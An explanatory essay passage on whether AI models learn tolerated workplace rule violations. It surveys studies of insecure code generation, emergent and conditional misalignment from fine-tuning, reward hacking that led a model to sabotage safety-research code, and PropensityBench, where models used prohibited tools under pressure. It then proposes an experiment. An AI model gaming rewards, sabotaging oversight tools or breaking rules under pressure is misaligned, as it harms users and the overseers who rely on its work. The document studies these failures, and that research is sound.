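These systems pass on the effects of misconduct without committing it. A risk score can send an officer to the wrong address, but it can't plant evidence or write a false report. An AI system that does the same work as the people in its training data provides a closer test of whether AI systems absorb tolerated violations.

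### Insecure code

Programmers often write code with known kinds of security flaws, and their coworkers often accept it because it works. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant trained on public code, in 89 situations where such a flaw could arise. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

Later models wrote much better code but still left many security flaws. For the 2025 benchmark BaxBench, Mark Vero and colleagues asked models to build server software in 392 tasks and then attacked the results. On average, their attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. The same year, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. In December 2025 Songwen Zhao and colleagues reported on 200 tasks from real software projects.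 A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 61 percent of the tasks, but solutions that were both working and secure for only 10.5 percent.

The tasks differed too much for these figures to show a trend, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The cause is also uncertain. A model may leave out a safety check because the programmers whose code it was trained on did, or because nobody asked for one and the program runs without it.

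Researchers can isolate the first cause by fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. One such experiment shows that a model can learn a bad working habit from examples alone. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions were insecure and carried no warning to the user. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code on such tasks, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time.

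### From bad code to other misconduct

More surprisingly, Betley and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model also misbehaved outside programming. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Its answers included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned, roughly, when its conduct conflicts with what its developers and users want.

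They also trained control models, one on secure solutions and another on the same insecure solutions with requests that explained why the user needed flawed code, for example for a class. Neither showed the broad effect in their tests. The insecure code therefore wasn't enough by itself to cause the effect, and the context in which the model produced the code also mattered.

According to Nature Asia's English summary, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that this kind of training erodes the safe conduct that earlier training established. If so, developers may be able to repair the damage with more of the earlier training.

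Every training example in the study contained a flaw, whereas perhaps 30 percent of the records in an archive would show a skipped check, and developers would mix the archive with much other material. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the effect of such mixing. They combined the insecure code with helpful, harmless answers to ordinary requests, fine-tuned two OpenAI models on the mixture, and asked questions unrelated to code. In half of the tests, they added a cue by telling the models to write the answer inside a template that looked like computer code.

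| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good examples mostly limited the bad conduct to situations that resembled the bad examples. Models trained on a mixture with only 5 percent insecure code still showed some misalignment when the cue was present. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other food. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

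For an agent trained on workplace records, the cue would probably be a workplace similar to the one in the records. A developer might test the agent with general questions about honesty and find nothing wrong, then sell it to a company whose forms and software look like those in the records. However, poisonous recipes are much more extreme than a missing signature, and nobody knows whether a mild violation would spread the same way.

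### Reward hacking at Anthropic

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program might make it exit before the tests can fail.

The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it in reinforcement learning environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the tricks worked there. When the model learned to cheat, its conduct also became worse on other kinds of tests. Asked to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

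This study is closer to commercial practice than fine-tuning a model on 6,000 flawed programs, because the environments were real and the model learned from its score. But the researchers had taught the model the tricks beforehand and selected environments where it could use them. The study showed that ordinary training can produce this kind of spread under favourable conditions, not how often this happens in models that Anthropic releases. The model also didn't learn to cheat from any employee's records.

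Anthropic also tried to repair the model by training it further on human preferences in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

### Calling the shortcut permitted

A small change to the instructions worked better. When researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99 percent of the time in the training environments, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

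Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it with a harmless example, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without the instruction, but still often used capitals. The instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish a general habit.

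The mathematics of training suggests why. In the simplest case, a model chooses one answer from a list and gives the recorded answer a probability *p*. The push that training gives to the model's score for that answer is proportional to:

1 − *p*

If the model would write an insecure program 2 percent of the time without any instruction, the push is 0.98. If an instruction to write insecure code raises that probability to 60 percent, the push falls to 0.40, and some of it may apply only when the instruction is present. These invented numbers illustrate Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a less surprising example puts less pressure on the model to change.

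They also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of misconduct from insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained small models on programs that cheated to pass a visible test. When the training instructions described this shortcut, explicitly asking for programs that would pass only that test, the models later cheated less and produced more correct solutions.

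People in an office where everybody skips a required second signature treat the omission as normal, and their messages may convey that to a model trained on them. If this has the same effect as training instructions that permit the omission, the model may learn to skip signatures without becoming more dishonest in general. It could then do very well on a company's tests for lying and sabotage and still skip signatures.

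A developer who knows about the practice could label it more precisely, for example by stating in the instructions that staff at this company skip the second signature. Given the results from Wichers and colleagues, this might stop the agent from skipping signatures elsewhere. But the wording matters. In a test on flattery, an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was.

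Permission given in training can also become a cue for misconduct later. Dubiński and colleagues retested the control in which users wanted insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 7.1 percent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o models showed hardly any such effect. In other experiments, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the original could bring the misconduct back. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to what Anthropic did, reduced the effect. When prompts included the exact training instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers.

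In the experiments, the developer gave permission during training and withdrew it afterwards. An office's own culture can't reproduce this useful part of the technique, because an agent working in the office where the records came from would keep seeing the same messages that treat the shortcut as normal.

### Pressure without bad examples

A model may also break a rule when no example has taught it to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models in simulated jobs involving computer security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources and securing its own survival. Each model had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. One tool was safe, and the instructions prohibited the other and explained the harm it would do.

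The safe tool never worked. Each time a model used it correctly, the model received an error message saying that the underlying software had failed. Over 12 further stages, messages increased the pressure on the model, for example by bringing a deadline closer or warning of financial losses. The main score was the share of tasks in which the model used the prohibited tool at any stage.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless name for the prohibited tool |
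|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether the rules allowed the prohibited tool, and more than 99 percent of the answers were "no". So ignorance of the rule can't explain the violations. Officers in the scandal-prone police department likewise knew that bribery was wrong but wouldn't report it. Renaming the tool greatly changed how most models behaved, although the warnings stayed the same. Edwin Sutherland might have called the harmless name a definition favourable to breaking the rule.

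The scores exaggerate what pressure did, because models under pressure also had more chances to fail. A model with a constant 4.7 percent chance of using the prohibited tool at each of 13 stages would use it at least once in about 47 percent of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.47

This is almost exactly GPT-4o's result under pressure. But the calculation treats the stages as independent, and they aren't, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. It also can't easily explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's result, since it predicts only about 39 percent. More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. A comparison group that received the same number of neutral messages would show how large that effect was.

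The benchmark also gave models no permitted way to finish the task, so they had to break the rule or give up. Most workplaces offer a slower, permitted way, such as waiting for an engineer's approval. A model with that option might break the rule less often, or it might still break it to save time.

The benchmark suggests that, as with the sales targets at Wells Fargo, an employer could remove every bad example and still get violations by setting an impossible task. The models may have learned this behavior, however, because they all trained on human writing, in which people often cut corners before a deadline. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved almost identically without pressure but very differently under it, which suggests that their developers' training choices matter a good deal.

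### Removing the bad examples

The most obvious way to stop a model from learning violations is to delete examples of them from its training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training models from scratch. The models resisted a large amount of later training on that subject, with no apparent loss of other abilities. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it during a task. An agent whose training data contained no violations could likewise pick up a shortcut from old messages in the office where it works.

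Filters can find text about dangerous viruses by its distinctive words, but a skipped approval may leave no text to find. PredPol says it excludes drug offences and traffic citations to avoid officers' bias, but Richardson and colleagues objected that officers use discretion in recording other crimes too. In New York, some precinct commanders persuaded victims not to file complaints so that serious crime would appear to fall, and no filter could find those missing complaints.

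Even a good filter misses some violations. In the earlier invented archive of 1,000 records, 300 contain a skipped check. A filter that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly discards 5 percent of the others leaves 30 violations among 695 records, or about 4 percent. That is close to the 5 percent of insecure code that still had an effect in the mixing experiments, although a skipped check may well be less harmful than insecure code.

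### Training on good conduct afterwards

Training a model on good examples after the bad ones has produced better results than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless answers. Misaligned answers fell to about 0.1 percent without the coding cue and 0.41 percent with it. This is good evidence that later training can override earlier training. However, the questions tested for wider misconduct, so they didn't show whether the model still wrote insecure code.

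Training on written principles has also produced large improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported training models to consider explicit rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models recognized more often that they were being tested, which also made covert actions less likely. The rules addressed deception, which may not include skipping a check when everyone in the office knows about it.

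Developers also publish general standards for their models. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and says it uses the document in training. Under the constitution, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, allowing for the differences between an AI system and a person. Its examples of professional standards include doing careful work even if nobody will check it and being honest about mistakes. The constitution also says that if Claude can't complete a task within the rules, it should report this rather than bypass a safeguard.

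The constitution's standard is what an exemplary professional would do, which may be very different from what a typical one does. A typical mechanic at the aircraft factory owned a tap, but an exemplary one might have asked for faster approvals. The standard also allows exceptions that serve the purpose of a rule, such as giving a patient medicine without scanning it when the scanner is broken, and recording the reason.

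An AI system can still pick up tolerated violations from its instructions. Under the constitution, Claude should follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. This is sensible, since new employees can't demand an explanation for everything, but a company could describe a tolerated violation as a policy, and Claude might follow it. A model could also come across such violations in files or in the output of its tools. Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instructions found there have no authority by default, so a model should treat a manager's old message telling everybody to ignore the approval form only as information.

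These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, but they can't show how often the models behave that way. The PropensityBench results for Claude Sonnet 4 don't show this either, because Anthropic released the model before it published the constitution. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how often its agents skip a required check in ordinary office tasks, with and without the constitution in their training.

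### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on records of violations that a real workplace tolerated and then gave it similar work. Such an experiment would train two copies of one model, each on a different version of the same archive. One version would keep the skipped checks. In the other, researchers would rewrite those records to show the employee performing the check, and change later records to match. Deleting the records instead would leave the second model with fewer examples of rushed jobs, because employees probably skip checks most often on those jobs.

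Both models would then attempt new tasks in which they could skip the check and still appear to succeed. The researchers would count skipped checks from the software's logs, without relying on the model's own account. They would then give both models the same training on explicit principles and repeat the tests. The share of tasks with a skipped check might look like this, with invented numbers:

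| Training archive | Before training on principles | After training on principles |
|---|---|---|
| With tolerated violations | 32% | 6% |
| Without them | 4% | 3% |

The archive would have raised the rate by 28 percentage points at first and by 3 points after the later training. Both positions would then be partly right, because the model would have learned the shortcut and the principles would have removed about nine-tenths of the effect. If the first row stayed near 32 percent after the later training, the case that the principles override the shortcut would look weak. If the two rows were the same from the start, the archive's violations would not have mattered.

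The researchers should also repeat the tasks under a tight deadline. If both models skipped the same number of extra checks, pressure would explain the increase. A larger increase in the model trained on violations would suggest that later training had hidden the habit until the deadline was tight. Testing the models in both the original company's software and an unfamiliar system would show whether the habit depended on cues from the archive. A third version of the archive, in which managers' messages openly permit the shortcut, would test whether permission limits the spread of misconduct when that permission comes from a workplace rather than a researcher's instruction.

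The researchers would need about 750 tasks for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 6 and 3 percent. They would also need to train several copies on each archive, because chance affects training too. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the rate of an unwanted behaviour after a particular instruction ranged from 0 to 90 percent among copies trained in the same way.

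Software would be a good place to start because many projects keep a public record of each change, who reviewed it and what later broke. Researchers could use these records to find changes that programmers approved without the required review, and the later failures would help them tell harmless shortcuts from dangerous ones. They could run the experiment without buying anyone's private messages.
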